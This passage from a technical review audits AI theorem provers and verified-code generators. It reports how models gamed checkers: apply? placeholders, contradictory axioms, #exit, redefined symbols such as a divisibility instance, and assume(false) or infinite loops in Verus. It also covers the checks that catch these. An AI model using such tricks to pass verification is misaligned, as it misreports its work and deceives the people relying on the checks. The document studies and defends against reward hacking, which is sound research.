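The eleven proofs therefore count as shortcuts only if the rules of the task forbid `native_decide`, as Comparator's do. In that case, the shortcut rate in the Kimina release is 11 of 197 released proofs, or 5.6%. Otherwise it is zero. Proving the eleven theorems again without the tactic would remove the doubt.

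Kimina's 197 proofs cover 80.7% of the 244 test problems, which matches the score that DeepSeek's paper lists for the 72B Kimina model at 8,192 attempts per problem. Without the eleven proofs that use `native_decide`, the score would be at least 76.2% (186 of 244). It could be higher, because the model may also have found proofs of some of those eleven problems that don't use `native_decide`.

### What released proofs leave out

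A released proof has been selected from many attempts. DeepSeek's 671B model made up to 8,192 attempts at each of 244 test problems, or up to two million in total. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 61.9%, which implies about 1.2 million passing attempts. DeepSeek published 217 of these, one for each solved problem, or about one in 5,700.

This selection can hide shortcuts. The release contains no rejected attempts, so it would look the same if the model had written `sorry` in a fifth of its outputs and the checker had caught every one. On easy problems, a rare spurious pass is unlikely to be the published proof. Developers can also remove a bad proof once someone finds it, as DeepSeek did.

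The 438 proofs aren't a random sample of raw passes, so finding no shortcuts among them doesn't give a valid limit on how often the model uses shortcuts. If they were a random sample, that result would put the true rate below about 0.7% with 95% confidence.

These models can now solve all but a few miniF2F problems. The DeepSeek release that ProofGate audited did not include PutnamBench, which is harder and where spurious passes matter more. The releases also come from finished provers and include no counts from successive stages of training.

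The audits are much better evidence about scores. The kernel accepts a proof for nearly all the problems that DeepSeek and Kimina counted as solved, and a pass@k score requires only an accepted proof. The remaining question is whether the problems themselves are correct.

### Proven faults in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checkers on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, 10,318 problem entries in all. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, but the paper counts only 398 of these as proven faults. The table shows nine of the 13 versions.

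| Benchmark version | Problems | Findings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected by hand | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 version, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, the same version after later fixes | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Numina's test set | 244 | 37 | 1 |
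| miniF2F, corrected by the company Harmonic | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Most findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean assigns a value to many expressions that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined or evaluates differently. Dividing by zero gives zero, for example, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. For each subtraction `a - b` of natural numbers, a checker tries to prove from the problem's hypotheses that `b` is no larger than `a`, and reports a finding if it can't. The team labeled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 to be real problems.

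The total of 4,833 is therefore not a count of errors. It also counts a fault more than once if the fault appears in several versions of a benchmark. The raw number can be misleading because findings can increase even as proven faults decrease. In Kaiyu Yang's miniF2F, later fixes cut the proven faults from 13 to 6, while the findings rose from 79 to 135.

The 398 proven faults are stronger evidence. In 79 cases, a checker found specific values that make the statement false. In others, it proved that the hypotheses contradict each other. But exactly half of the 398 are axiom declarations in ProverBench. The checker flags any axiom that a problem file declares, so these flags don't show that the axioms are contradictory. Outside ProverBench, the audit found 190 proven faults in 9,993 entries, or about 1.9 per 100.

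Automated checks also miss statements that are valid Lean but easier than the original question. One miniF2F problem defines an operation by $a * b = a^b + b^a$ and asks for 2 * 6. Harmonic's version requires only a proof that $2^6 + 6^2 = 100$, so the prover never has to apply the definition. The table lists no proven faults for that version because the Lean statement is valid on its own. Similarly, contestants at the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad had to prove an inequality and determine when equality holds, but the usual Lean version leaves out the second part.

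Research problems can also be misstated when they are formalized. Harmonic's prover Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of problem 124 from the collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had intended.

### Loopholes in the evaluation

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe ways a prover can get undeserved credit even when the intended problem is sound. Besides the `apply?` bug and `native_decide`, they warn about benchmark files that contain axioms or `sorry`. If a file declares the desired result as an axiom, a prover can cite it instead of proving it. Later code can also cite a theorem that ends in `sorry`. They recommend Lean's keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without making it available to later proofs.

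The axiom check that Lean's reference manual recommends catches both of these.

Overly permissive tactics are harder to deal with. If someone writes a problem with the wrong number type, `decide` may prove it by a trivial calculation. The kernel accepts that proof and its axiom list contains nothing unexpected, so a better proof checker would not help, and someone has to correct the statement.

The paper predicts, as GasStationManager does on the forum, that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole they find. This is plausible, but the paper's only direct evidence is the three known DeepSeek proofs, which are too few to establish a general rule.

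### Contradictory axioms in ProverBench

DeepSeek released ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems, alongside DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Fifteen of the problems come from a recent high-school competition and 310 from textbooks and tutorials. Rute (2025) started a forum thread, *ProverBench*, about the benchmark's quality on 30 April, and other members soon found errors. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the problems contained an axiom.

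One problem concerns a linear function T on pairs of integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The task is to prove a formula for T. The Lean version states the two given values as axioms, but they apply to every additive function instead of one particular T. Eric Wieser showed that a contradiction follows immediately. In a shortened form, with names changed:

```lean
variable (f : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)        -- any additive function

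axiom value : f (1, 0) = 3       -- now asserted for every such function

theorem contradiction : False := by
  cases value 0                  -- the zero function gives 0 = 3
```

A prover can then use `contradiction` to prove the problem itself.

Some of the axioms may be less harmful. Thomas Zhu noticed that when a textbook exercise had parts (a) and (b), the Lean file for part (b) sometimes assumed the result of part (a) as an axiom. If part (a) is true and correctly translated, the axiom does not create a contradiction. Another member, Sabbir Rahman, pointed out that an ordinary hypothesis would have served the same purpose without changing Lean's logic.

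DeepSeek reported that its 671B model solved 192 ProverBench problems, or 59.1%. If a third of the benchmark's problems (about 108) contain axioms, then in the worst case the model solved all of these through contradictory axioms, and only 84 of its solutions are meaningful. The real effect is probably smaller, since not every axiom is contradictory. Rute noted in early May 2025 that DeepSeek had not released its ProverBench proofs. An axiom check of the proofs would quickly identify every solution that relied on one of these axioms.

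ProverBench also contains false statements, which no prover can legitimately prove. Niels Voss examined three consecutive number theory problems and found mistakes in all of them. One was a claim about prime numbers that is false for 2. In another, part of the theorem used a variable `z` that was not properly declared. A Lean convenience feature silently treats such a name as a new variable, which made the theorem false. Zhu recommended turning this feature off for any statement written by a language model, as did Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

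### A vacuous problem in miniF2F

The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` gives an equation involving the fourth root of 11 and asks for the value of a related expression. Numina's Lean version, which DeepSeek adapted for its tests, wrote the equation like this:

```lean
(h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5)
```

Lean evaluates the first exponent, `1 / 4`, using natural-number division, which rounds down to 0. Since 11 to the power 0 is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5. This is false, so the theorem is vacuous, and Zhu found that a single simplification command proves it.

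DeepSeek's model solved the problem with `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False` so that a contradiction in the hypotheses can finish the proof. Kimina-Prover did not solve it. Zhu suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught DeepSeek's model to recognize and exploit badly written statements, but one example can't show this. Looking for contradictory hypotheses is also an ordinary mathematical skill, and the model's proof of the Lean statement was correct.

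No check of the proof alone would flag this solution, because it uses neither `sorry` nor an unusual axiom. Removing the problem from DeepSeek's solved total would lower its test score from 217 to 216 of 244 (88.9% to 88.5%). The model might solve the corrected version, which is not difficult. Zhu submitted a correction on 1 May 2025, and Numina accepted it the same day.

### What the 15.2% misalignment figure can show

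Yang and colleagues also tried to estimate how many Lean statements differ in meaning from their English originals. They report a misalignment rate of 15.2% for DeepSeek's miniF2F test items. If the denominator is the 217 solved problems, that is 33 statements.

The method uses SBERT, a language model that converts a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things usually get similar embeddings. The standard way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

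$$\mathrm{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A misalignment rate computed from such scores is the share of pairs that fall below a chosen cutoff, so it depends on the cutoff.

This can reveal a Lean statement that is about the wrong subject or omits a large part of the question, but it is poorly suited to the errors described above. The faulty and corrected versions of `mathd_algebra_275` differ only in the type of number used for `1 / 4`, so their embeddings would probably be almost the same. A faithful translation could also get a low score because Lean code looks very different from English.

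Yang and colleagues support the figure by noting that it is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts found in a separate project, ReForm. But two methods can give similar totals while flagging different problems. Two random selections of 33 problems from the same 217 would have only about five in common. Validating the method would require comparing its verdicts with the experts' problem by problem.

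Language models that read both versions of a problem are also unreliable at this task. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested several on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. Newer models may do better. For now, the 15.2% is best treated as a rough estimate of how many statements deserve a closer look. Subtracting it from DeepSeek's score would be wrong, partly because a mistranslated problem can be harder than the original.

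### Scores after repairs

Correcting a benchmark can raise or lower a prover's score. The prover may lose a point if the original statement was too easy, and it may gain one if the original was false and so could not be proved.

| Repair | Prover | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two PutnamBench statements that were too easy | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 49 | 47 |
| 20 unprovable statements from four benchmarks | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 0 | 3 |
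| The same 20 statements | Kimina-Prover-8B | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows come from an experiment by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. They chose 20 problems with proven faults, corrected them by hand, and tested both provers on the old and new versions. Because all the original statements were unprovable, the scores could only rise. The experiment shows that false statements can lower scores, but it doesn't measure the net effect of repairing a whole benchmark.

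The same paper reports the opposite result for ProofNet. Many of the original statements were weaker than the textbook problems, and the tested provers had lower pass rates on the corrected version, ProofNet#. DeepSeek tested its models on a translation of the original ProofNet, so its score of 37.1% may be somewhat too high.

DeepSeek corrected three miniF2F statements before testing its models. One was meant to express that the first n odd numbers add up to n², but a misplaced parenthesis put the "+ 1" outside the sum, which made the equation false for every n except 1. DeepSeek reported that it solved all 16 of the benchmark's induction problems after the repairs, including this one, which had been impossible to prove as originally written.

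Rute expected that fully correcting miniF2F could raise DeepSeek's score, because he thought the benchmark contained more false statements than vacuous ones. Other problems are true but harder than intended. In one, the prover must handle extra cases that a student would ignore, because Lean defines division by zero as zero.

The repairs have also made scores harder to compare. Google DeepMind tests its prover AlphaProof on its own version of miniF2F, which leaves out all known false statements and strengthens many others to match the English. Removing false statements tends to raise the percentage solved, while strengthening others tends to lower it. AlphaProof's score is therefore not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 88.9%, even though both are called miniF2F results.

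## Spurious passes found during Lean proof search and training

Released proofs show little about how often a model tries shortcuts, but two papers from 2026 report counts from proof search and training. In a tree search rewarded by the Lean compiler, one prover seemed to solve 44 hard problems, but 19 of them had no valid proof. In a reinforcement learning run that went wrong, 71% of the accepted proofs broke the rules.

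### How the tree search works

Vamshi and Yang's *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of options and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. Here each node is a partial proof plan in plain English. In the main experiments a single language model plays three roles: it extends plans, judges them and writes Lean proofs from them. One round goes as follows:

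1. The search picks a promising plan.
2. The model proposes four possible next steps, which become four new plans.
3. For each new plan, the model writes $S$ complete Lean proofs.
4. A server compiles the proofs. The share that pass is the compiler reward, between 0 and 1.
5. The model also rates each new plan five times, and the average, scaled to between 0 and 1, is the critic reward.
6. The search adds the two rewards and credits the total to every plan on the path back to the root.

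To pick a plan, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child $n$ with the highest value of

$$Q(n) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent of } n)}{N(n)}}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the average reward so far and $N(n)$ is the number of visits. The second term favors plans that the search has rarely tried. Four rounds give $4 \times 4 \times S$ proof attempts per problem, so a budget of 32 attempts means two proofs per plan. At that budget, one spurious pass adds 0.5 to a reward whose maximum is 2.

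The provers are frozen, so the search changes which plans a model works on but never updates the model. The experiment therefore measures how often a trained prover gets spurious passes and how more searching affects that rate, but not what training on this reward would do.

### Scores before and after the audit

The search counts a proof as a success if it compiles and a scan finds no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled, for three provers on four benchmarks, and rejected any that depended on `sorryAx`. They found such proofs only with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench. The table compares the tree search with ordinary sampling, in which the model writes each proof directly from the problem.

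| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 659 problems | Accepted as solved | Failed the audit | Left | Shortcut rate, share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, 32 attempts | 13 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Ordinary sampling, 128 attempts | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search, 32 attempts | 27 | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search, 128 attempts | 44 | 19 | 25 | 43% |

With ordinary sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts added five solutions, four of them spurious. One would expect this on a hard benchmark.

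The audit also reverses the ranking of two provers. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model appears to beat Goedel-Prover-V2-8B by 44 problems to 36. After the audit, DeepSeek's count falls to 25, while Goedel's stays at 36.

At 128 attempts, tree search produced 19 spurious solutions, compared with 8 without it. But it also found more genuine ones, so the share of accepted solutions that used the shortcut barely changed. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the increase to the search procedure. Their caution seems right, because they ran PutnamBench only once per setting, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur about one time in twenty even if both methods were equally prone to the shortcut.

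The compiler reward is also an unlikely cause. It stays at zero throughout a problem's search tree until some proof passes, and by then the problem already counts as solved. A spurious pass could still draw the remaining attempts away from a plan that would have led to a real proof. The different prompts may matter more, because the search gives the model many plans and asks it to state each step as a separate intermediate claim.

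After the audit, ordinary sampling from the 7B model solved 9 PutnamBench problems with 32 attempts and 10 with 128. DeepSeek had reported the same numbers for this model with written-out reasoning, and 11 and 15 without it. The Lean version and prompts differ, so the exact match is partly luck, but it does make it more likely that much of the model's surprising advantage without reasoning was spurious.

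All of these rates are per problem. Vamshi and Yang audited every compiled proof but don't report how many there were, so the rate per compiled proof is unknown.

### Probably not the Lean 4.9.0 bug

Vamshi and Yang attribute the bad proofs to the bug behind the DeepSeek incident and report that it persists in Lean 4.15.0, which they used. A simpler explanation fits better because the symptoms differ. In the original cases, Lean never added the theorem, so `#print axioms` reported an unknown name. In their proofs, the theorem existed and its axiom list included `sorryAx`.

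The one proof they print is for problem B5 from the 1997 Putnam competition. The task is to show that a tower of n twos and a tower of n − 1 twos leave the same remainder when divided by n. The model set up an induction and, at the difficult step, tried one tactic after another. In simplified form:

```lean
(try omega) <;>       -- arithmetic solver
(try simp_all) <;>    -- simplifier
(try apply?)          -- library search
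```

`try` lets the proof continue when a tactic fails. None of the earlier tactics closed the goal, and `apply?` filled it with a placeholder. The proof contains neither of the `Cardinal` items that DeepSeek described in the earlier exploit.

According to Zhu's analysis of the original bug, Lean has shown its usual `sorry` warning for such theorems since version 4.13.0. The acceptance test probably missed the warning because it searched the source text for the word `sorry`. If so, the model did not need a bug in Lean to pass, and treating the warning as a failure would have caught these proofs.

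### A training run that learned to cheat

LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese technology company Meituan, learned by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, compile them and revise them after errors. Meituan's LongCat team (2026) reports in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that the share of training attempts that passed surged around step 80.

The team traced the surge to the open-source checking pipeline that supplied the reward. The pipeline required the file to compile and the target theorem to match the original, but the model could edit everything else in the file. It had a legitimate reason to do so, since it often proves a theorem by first adding helper lemmas. But the same freedom let it change what the theorem meant. The team found nine patterns of cheating, which fall into four groups:

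- **Replacing or hiding the theorem.** The model proves a trivial statement under the same name, or writes `#exit`, which makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem.
- **Adding assumptions.** The model declares `False` as an axiom, or adds a contradictory premise with the keyword `variable`.
- **Changing definitions.** The model redefines a function in the statement, changes a definition supplied with the problem, or changes the meaning of a symbol.
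- **Interfering with Lean's processing.** The model adds macros or new syntax, or uses markers such as `unsafe` to get around the check that stops a proof from relying on itself.

A changed symbol is especially hard to spot. The team illustrates it with a 2025 Putnam problem about divisors:

```lean
local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

This line redefines "divides" for natural numbers so that every number divides every other. The theorem below it is now easy to prove, but its text is unchanged, so a text comparison would miss the change. `#print axioms` reports nothing suspicious because the proof of the altered theorem is valid. A tool that compares the statements after Lean has translated them would catch the change, because the translated version records which definition of divisibility it uses.

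The LongCat team wrote a parser that turns the original problem and the submitted proof into syntax trees, compares the trees, and looks for forbidden constructs. They added this check to the reward and restarted training from step 80. To measure the effect, they had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs accepted, out of 1,024 | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
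|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also keeps the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Also passes the syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

Under the old reward, 713 of the 999 raw passes failed the new check, a shortcut rate of 71%. In the DeepSeek discussion, Rute had argued that a model with a general shortcut would appear to solve everything. The LongCat model nearly did, with a raw pass rate of 97.6%. Its shortcuts spread much further than `apply?` did in DeepSeek's model, probably because they work on almost any problem.

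The model trained on the old reward also produced far fewer valid proofs, 286 against 499. Once a shortcut works on nearly every problem, a genuine proof gets no more reward than the shortcut. The team gives no figures for step 80, so it is unclear whether the model lost some of its ability or only stopped improving.

After the repair, 203 of the model's 702 raw passes (29%) still failed the syntax-tree check, although the team writes that the repair effectively suppressed the cheating. Sixteen steps may have been too few to remove behavior the model had learned by step 80. Without another count, at step 80 or later, it isn't clear how fast the rate was falling.

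These percentages measure broken rules, and the share of worthless proofs may be different. Harmless new notation could fail the check, and the team reports no rate of false rejections. The check could also miss shortcuts such as `native_decide`, which isn't among the nine patterns but appears in a proof outline the team prints for a 1969 Putnam problem. The team also doesn't say how often each pattern occurred.

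The team doesn't report benchmark scores with and without the new check, so readers can't use the 71% to correct its published results of 97.1% on miniF2F and 41.5% on PutnamBench. It says it screened benchmark proofs for hacks. When it judged a benchmark statement unfaithful to the original problem, it also substituted a version written by its own model, which makes the scores harder to compare with those of other provers.

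### What other prover reports disclose

Other recent reports on provers trained with reinforcement learning describe the criteria for accepting a proof as correct, but they don't appear to give comparable rates of shortcuts during training.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an especially risky setup in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. They trained one version of their prover from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which has the known `apply?` habit, and tested it in Lean 4.9.0, which has the bug. The reward was about 1 for compiling, plus a smaller amount for correct formatting. They trained on statements the model could prove in one to four of eight attempts, so a statement could qualify through spurious passes alone. Their reported gain of about two percentage points on miniF2F is probably real, since DeepSeek's model rarely got spurious passes there. An axiom audit on harder problems would be more informative.

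*Goedel-Prover-V2* could also have learned to produce these spurious proofs. Its initial training data came from both sizes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and its developers evaluated it in a preview of Lean 4.9.0. But Vamshi and Yang found no proof by the 8B model that depended on `sorryAx`, even among its 36 PutnamBench solutions from tree search. If the training data contained any spurious proofs, the model apparently didn't learn to produce them often.

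ByteDance gave its prover a reward of 1 when the Lean compiler verified a complete proof and −1 otherwise, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). The share of training attempts that passed rose from about 50% to almost 90% over more than 1,000 steps. There is good evidence that this rise did not come from a general shortcut, although a similar rise was a warning sign for LongCat. Used on its own, the trained prover solved only 10 of 100 problems in FATE-X, a benchmark at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. A trick that worked on any statement would have solved the other 90, but this result does not rule out a rare shortcut.

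ByteDance also trains a separate model to write proof outlines, which may use `sorry` because another model will prove the lemmas later. Lean can accept an outline whose unproved lemmas are false, so ByteDance has a language model check each lemma, and a single false one makes the reward −1. For complete proofs, the example code in the earlier *Seed-Prover* (2025) ends with `#print axioms`, but this doesn't show whether the axiom list affected the reward.

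| System | Acceptance test | Shortcut found | Rate and denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B in *Reward-Oracle MCTS* | Compiles, no `sorry` found | Goal left unproved by `apply?` | 19 of 44 problems accepted as solved (tree search, 128 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B Kimina prover in the same study | Same | No dependence on `sorryAx` | 0 of all compiled proofs |
| *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, old reward | Compiles, target theorem matches | Nine patterns | 713 of 999 raw passes |
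| *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, repaired reward | Same two tests, before the syntax-tree check | Not broken down | 203 of 702 raw passes |
| Kimina-Prover-72B | Lean checker | `native_decide`, if the rules forbid it | 11 of 197 released proofs |
| *Goedel-Prover-V2* | Lean verification, 4.9.0 preview in evaluation | None reported | No training rate found |
| *Seed-Prover 1.5* | Lean compiler, 4.22.0 in evaluation | None reported | No training rate found |
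| *Leanabell-Prover-V2* | Compiles, plus a format reward | None reported | No training rate found |

The rates in the table aren't a ranking, because they use different denominators and the systems had different opportunities to cheat.

### Stricter checks during training

Like GasStationManager, Ammanamanchi and colleagues want the strictest available check inside the training loop. Speed is a problem because a single training step can produce thousands of proofs. In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) compared three strict checkers on 1,000 real requests to their company's Lean service. The median time per proof was about 1 second for their own checker, 10 seconds for SafeVerify and 96 seconds for Comparator. At the overall speeds they measured on one 16-core machine, checking 1,024 proofs would take about 40 minutes, 2.7 hours and 11 hours respectively.

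AXLE's checker rejects `sorry`, unusual axioms, `unsafe` code and theorems that don't match a separate reference file. To save time, it assumes that everything in Lean's environment passed the normal kernel check, so someone can deliberately construct a false proof that it accepts. Xin and colleagues found no naturally occurring request that passed their checker but failed a stricter one, Comparator, because the proof was unsound. This is encouraging, but the sample of accepted proofs is small. The two checkers agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator finished in time, but they accepted only 58 of them. Finding no unsound proofs among 58 is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%.

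Another option is to detect checker failures during training. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) suggested adding statements known to be false to the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the checker must have a fault. A variant includes both a statement and its negation and flags a fault if both pass. Most of LongCat's shortcuts work just as well on false statements, so such a test might have exposed them before the pass rate surged.

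Rute doubted that language models would try hard to prove something blatantly false, so the test statements would have to be subtle. GasStationManager worried that if developers discard every model that fails the test, they may select models that cheat only on other problems.

GasStationManager also had language models read the proofs without access to Lean. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both detected that `apply?` left a gap in DeepSeek's spurious miniF2F proof. But both rejected one of DeepSeek's valid proofs because they couldn't follow a long chain of tactics. Newer models may do better, but a reward based on those verdicts would have penalized a correct proof.

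## Verified Rust: AlphaVerus self-training and general-purpose models

Lean provers usually start from a theorem that someone else wrote. Developers seeking verified Rust programs for training have much less to start from, since fewer than ten public repositories used Verus in late 2024. A system that produces its own data may therefore have to write the specifications too, which gives it another way to pass verification without doing the task.

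*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2025) gets around the shortage by using a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to translate Dafny programs into Verus. The accepted translations become examples in the prompts for the next round. The loop changes only these examples, not the model's weights, so any shortcut that spreads does so because the model imitates the examples in its prompt.

### Exploration, repair and critique

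The source material is 562 programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified Dafny code. The initial prompts contain a guide to Verus syntax and five examples from the Verus repository.

In the exploration stage, the model writes 256 translations of each program. Any that verify go straight to the critique stage. If none do, the ones with valid syntax go to a repair stage called Treefinement, a tree search in which each step rewrites the whole program in response to Verus's error messages. The search favors programs with a high score:

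$$s = \frac{n_{\text{ver}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{err}} - 0.03\,n_{\text{warn}}}{n_{\text{ver}} + n_{\text{unver}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{ver}}$ and $n_{\text{unver}}$ count the functions that verify and those that don't, and the other two terms count errors and warnings. If two of three functions verify and the third has one error, the score is about 0.63. If the model then puts `assume(false)` into the third function, all three verify and the search stops with a success. In a longer program with several failing functions, adding the same line to one of them would raise the score and steer the search toward that version.

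The critique stage removes such programs before they become examples. It has three parts. One is a set of hand-written rules that search the program text for `assume(false)`, for a marker that tells Verus to skip a piece of code, and for trivial preconditions. If the rules look only for the exact text `assume(false)`, they would miss an assumption of just the fact to be proved.

The second part is a language model that compares the Verus specification with the Dafny original. Verus checks for arithmetic overflow, so a translation often needs an extra limit on the input. The prompt therefore asks the model to judge whether such a limit is reasonable instead of requiring identical conditions. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a limit of 47 is acceptable, since the 47th is the largest that fits in an unsigned 32-bit number, but a limit of 5 is not.

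The third part looks for weak specifications by trying to exploit them. A model gets only the specification and makes 32 attempts at a trivial program that satisfies it. If one verifies, the system discards the translation. The prompt for this model includes an example much like this one:

```rust
fn power_of_two(n: u32) -> (p: u32)
    requires n <= 10000,
    ensures p == p,      // true of any number
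{ 0 }
```

### One accepted shortcut becomes many

To test the critique stage, Aggarwal and colleagues removed it and ran the loop on 100 DafnyBench programs. The model seemed to translate a large fraction of them. At first it used `assume(false)` in one program, but it soon used it "in all programs", while the number of correct translations leveled off. "All" probably refers to newly accepted translations rather than all 100 source programs, in which case the shortcut rate among those translations rose to nearly 100%.

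The starting rate may have been only one shortcut in 25,600 attempts, assuming the model made the usual 256 attempts at each program.

It could still spread quickly because of how the system builds its prompts. According to the paper's appendix, each prompt uses a random half of the example pool. A single accepted shortcut would then appear in the prompt for about 128 of the 256 attempts at every program in the next round. Suppose the model copies it only 1% of the time. The chance of at least one copy for a given program is

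$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$$

The 1% is invented, but the result shows that the process needs little imitation. The model can reuse `assume(false)` in any program without changes, whereas the loop invariants in a genuine proof usually fit only one program, so the model has to work out new ones each time.

After the researchers blocked the first shortcut by banning the phrase, the model wrote trivial specifications and found less common debugging features, including one that permits infinite loops. A function that never returns satisfies any postcondition, so the model can cheat by writing an infinite loop.

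The example pool also helps models that had no part in producing it. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval-Verus, a set of hand-written Verus tasks, rose from 27.1% to 37.7% with examples from the full system, including the critique stage. A pool full of shortcuts could presumably spread them to other models in the same way, so keeping the weights fixed gives only limited protection. It does make the damage easy to undo, because deleting the bad examples restores the original model, while deleting them after fine-tuning would not.

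### What the critique stage removed and missed

The full system produced 247 accepted translations, covering about 44% of the source programs. It also collected 579 "exploit pairs", each with a generated specification and a trivial program that satisfies it.

The 579 pairs show that weak specifications were common but don't show how often they occurred. Several pairs can come from the same specification, and the system produced many translations of each program over several rounds. The paper does not report how many verified translations entered the critique stage or how many each part rejected.

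Some bad translations got through, including one that the paper presents as a success. The original Dafny program computes a sequence that starts at 0. At each step n, it subtracts n if the previous value is larger than n, and adds n otherwise. The Verus version requires the result to equal n(n + 1)/2, the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The two agree up to n = 3, but at n = 4 the original gives 2 and the translation gives 10. The translation's proof is valid, but it is about a different function with a convenient formula. The rules and the search for trivial programs could easily miss this, but the comparison model should have caught it.

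Weak translations matter less for AlphaVerus's benchmark scores, because people wrote the test specifications. With 256 attempts per task, the system solved 32.9% of HumanEval-Verus, compared with 11.8% for the same model with ordinary examples. However, the critique stage runs only during translation, and the test, as described, counts any program that verifies. Searching the successful programs for escape hatches would make these scores more convincing.

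### General-purpose models on the Vericoding benchmark

AlphaVerus shows that selecting model outputs can make a shortcut more common. Judging how much training adds also requires knowing how often models cheat without that selection. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) provide a partial baseline in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave nine general-purpose models formal specifications and asked for both the code and the proof, without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the tasks. Tan later used tasks from this benchmark for training.

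| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by that model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

On most tasks, a model got one attempt and up to four repairs, each using the error messages from the previous try. Results are not directly comparable across languages because many of the tasks are machine translations of varying quality. The Lean row leaves out a separate set of 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 solved 38%.

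These results depend on checks for cheating. The Dafny and Verus task files use an assumption of `false` as a placeholder where the code should go, so an unsolved task already verifies. Without these checks, a model could pass by returning the placeholder unchanged.

The benchmark prevents this in two ways. The model writes only the text for marked gaps, which a script inserts into the original file, so the model cannot rewrite a postcondition to `ensures true`. A second script searches the model's text for known ways around the verifier, such as `assume(false)` and `sorry`. Bursuc and colleagues also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, turning the specification between them into a comment, but no model tried this.

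The team doesn't report how many outputs the checks rejected. Models evidently tried some shortcuts, because the list of forbidden patterns includes strategies the team discovered during the experiments. But a rejected output went back to the model with an error message, and the published success rates don't distinguish a model that cheated and then found a proof from one that never cheated.

For Lean, even a full count would be hard to interpret. The Dafny and Verus prompts forbid bypasses, but the Lean prompts allow `sorry` in early attempts to get feedback. Many rejections would therefore be for placeholders the model was allowed to use.

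### Weak specifications among the successes

The team also inspected about 120 successful outputs by hand, five chosen at random for each language and data source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. They found no cheating that the automatic checks had missed. For a simple random sample of 120, that result would be compatible with a missed-cheating rate of up to about 2.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the sample gave small data sources the same weight as large ones.

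One Lean task was supposed to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required the output to be sorted and, for every number x,

$$x \in \text{result} \iff \left(x \in \text{input} \;\wedge\; x \text{ occurs exactly once in result}\right)$$

A model returned the empty list, which satisfies the equivalence in the specification. The left side is always false because no number is in the list, and the right side is always false because no number occurs once in it. The specification should have required every input number to appear in the result, but its condition on duplicates is in the wrong place.

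Bursuc and colleagues describe this as the model exploiting an incomplete specification, but elsewhere they write that models "correctly" gave trivial solutions to weak specifications. The second description seems fairer, because the model may have had no information showing that the empty list was unwanted. The models normally received no English description, and the benchmark withheld the unit test that showed the expected output. In Tan's experiment, by contrast, the prompts explained each task in English.

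Translation was again a major source of weak specifications. One Dafny task used undefined functions for splitting text into lines and words. The model that translated the task into Verus made these functions always return the word "dummy" and replaced the condition for valid input with `true`. The benchmark used a language model to compare translations with their originals, much as AlphaVerus does, but about a quarter of the inspected successes still had problems.

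### Coding agents on real Rust systems

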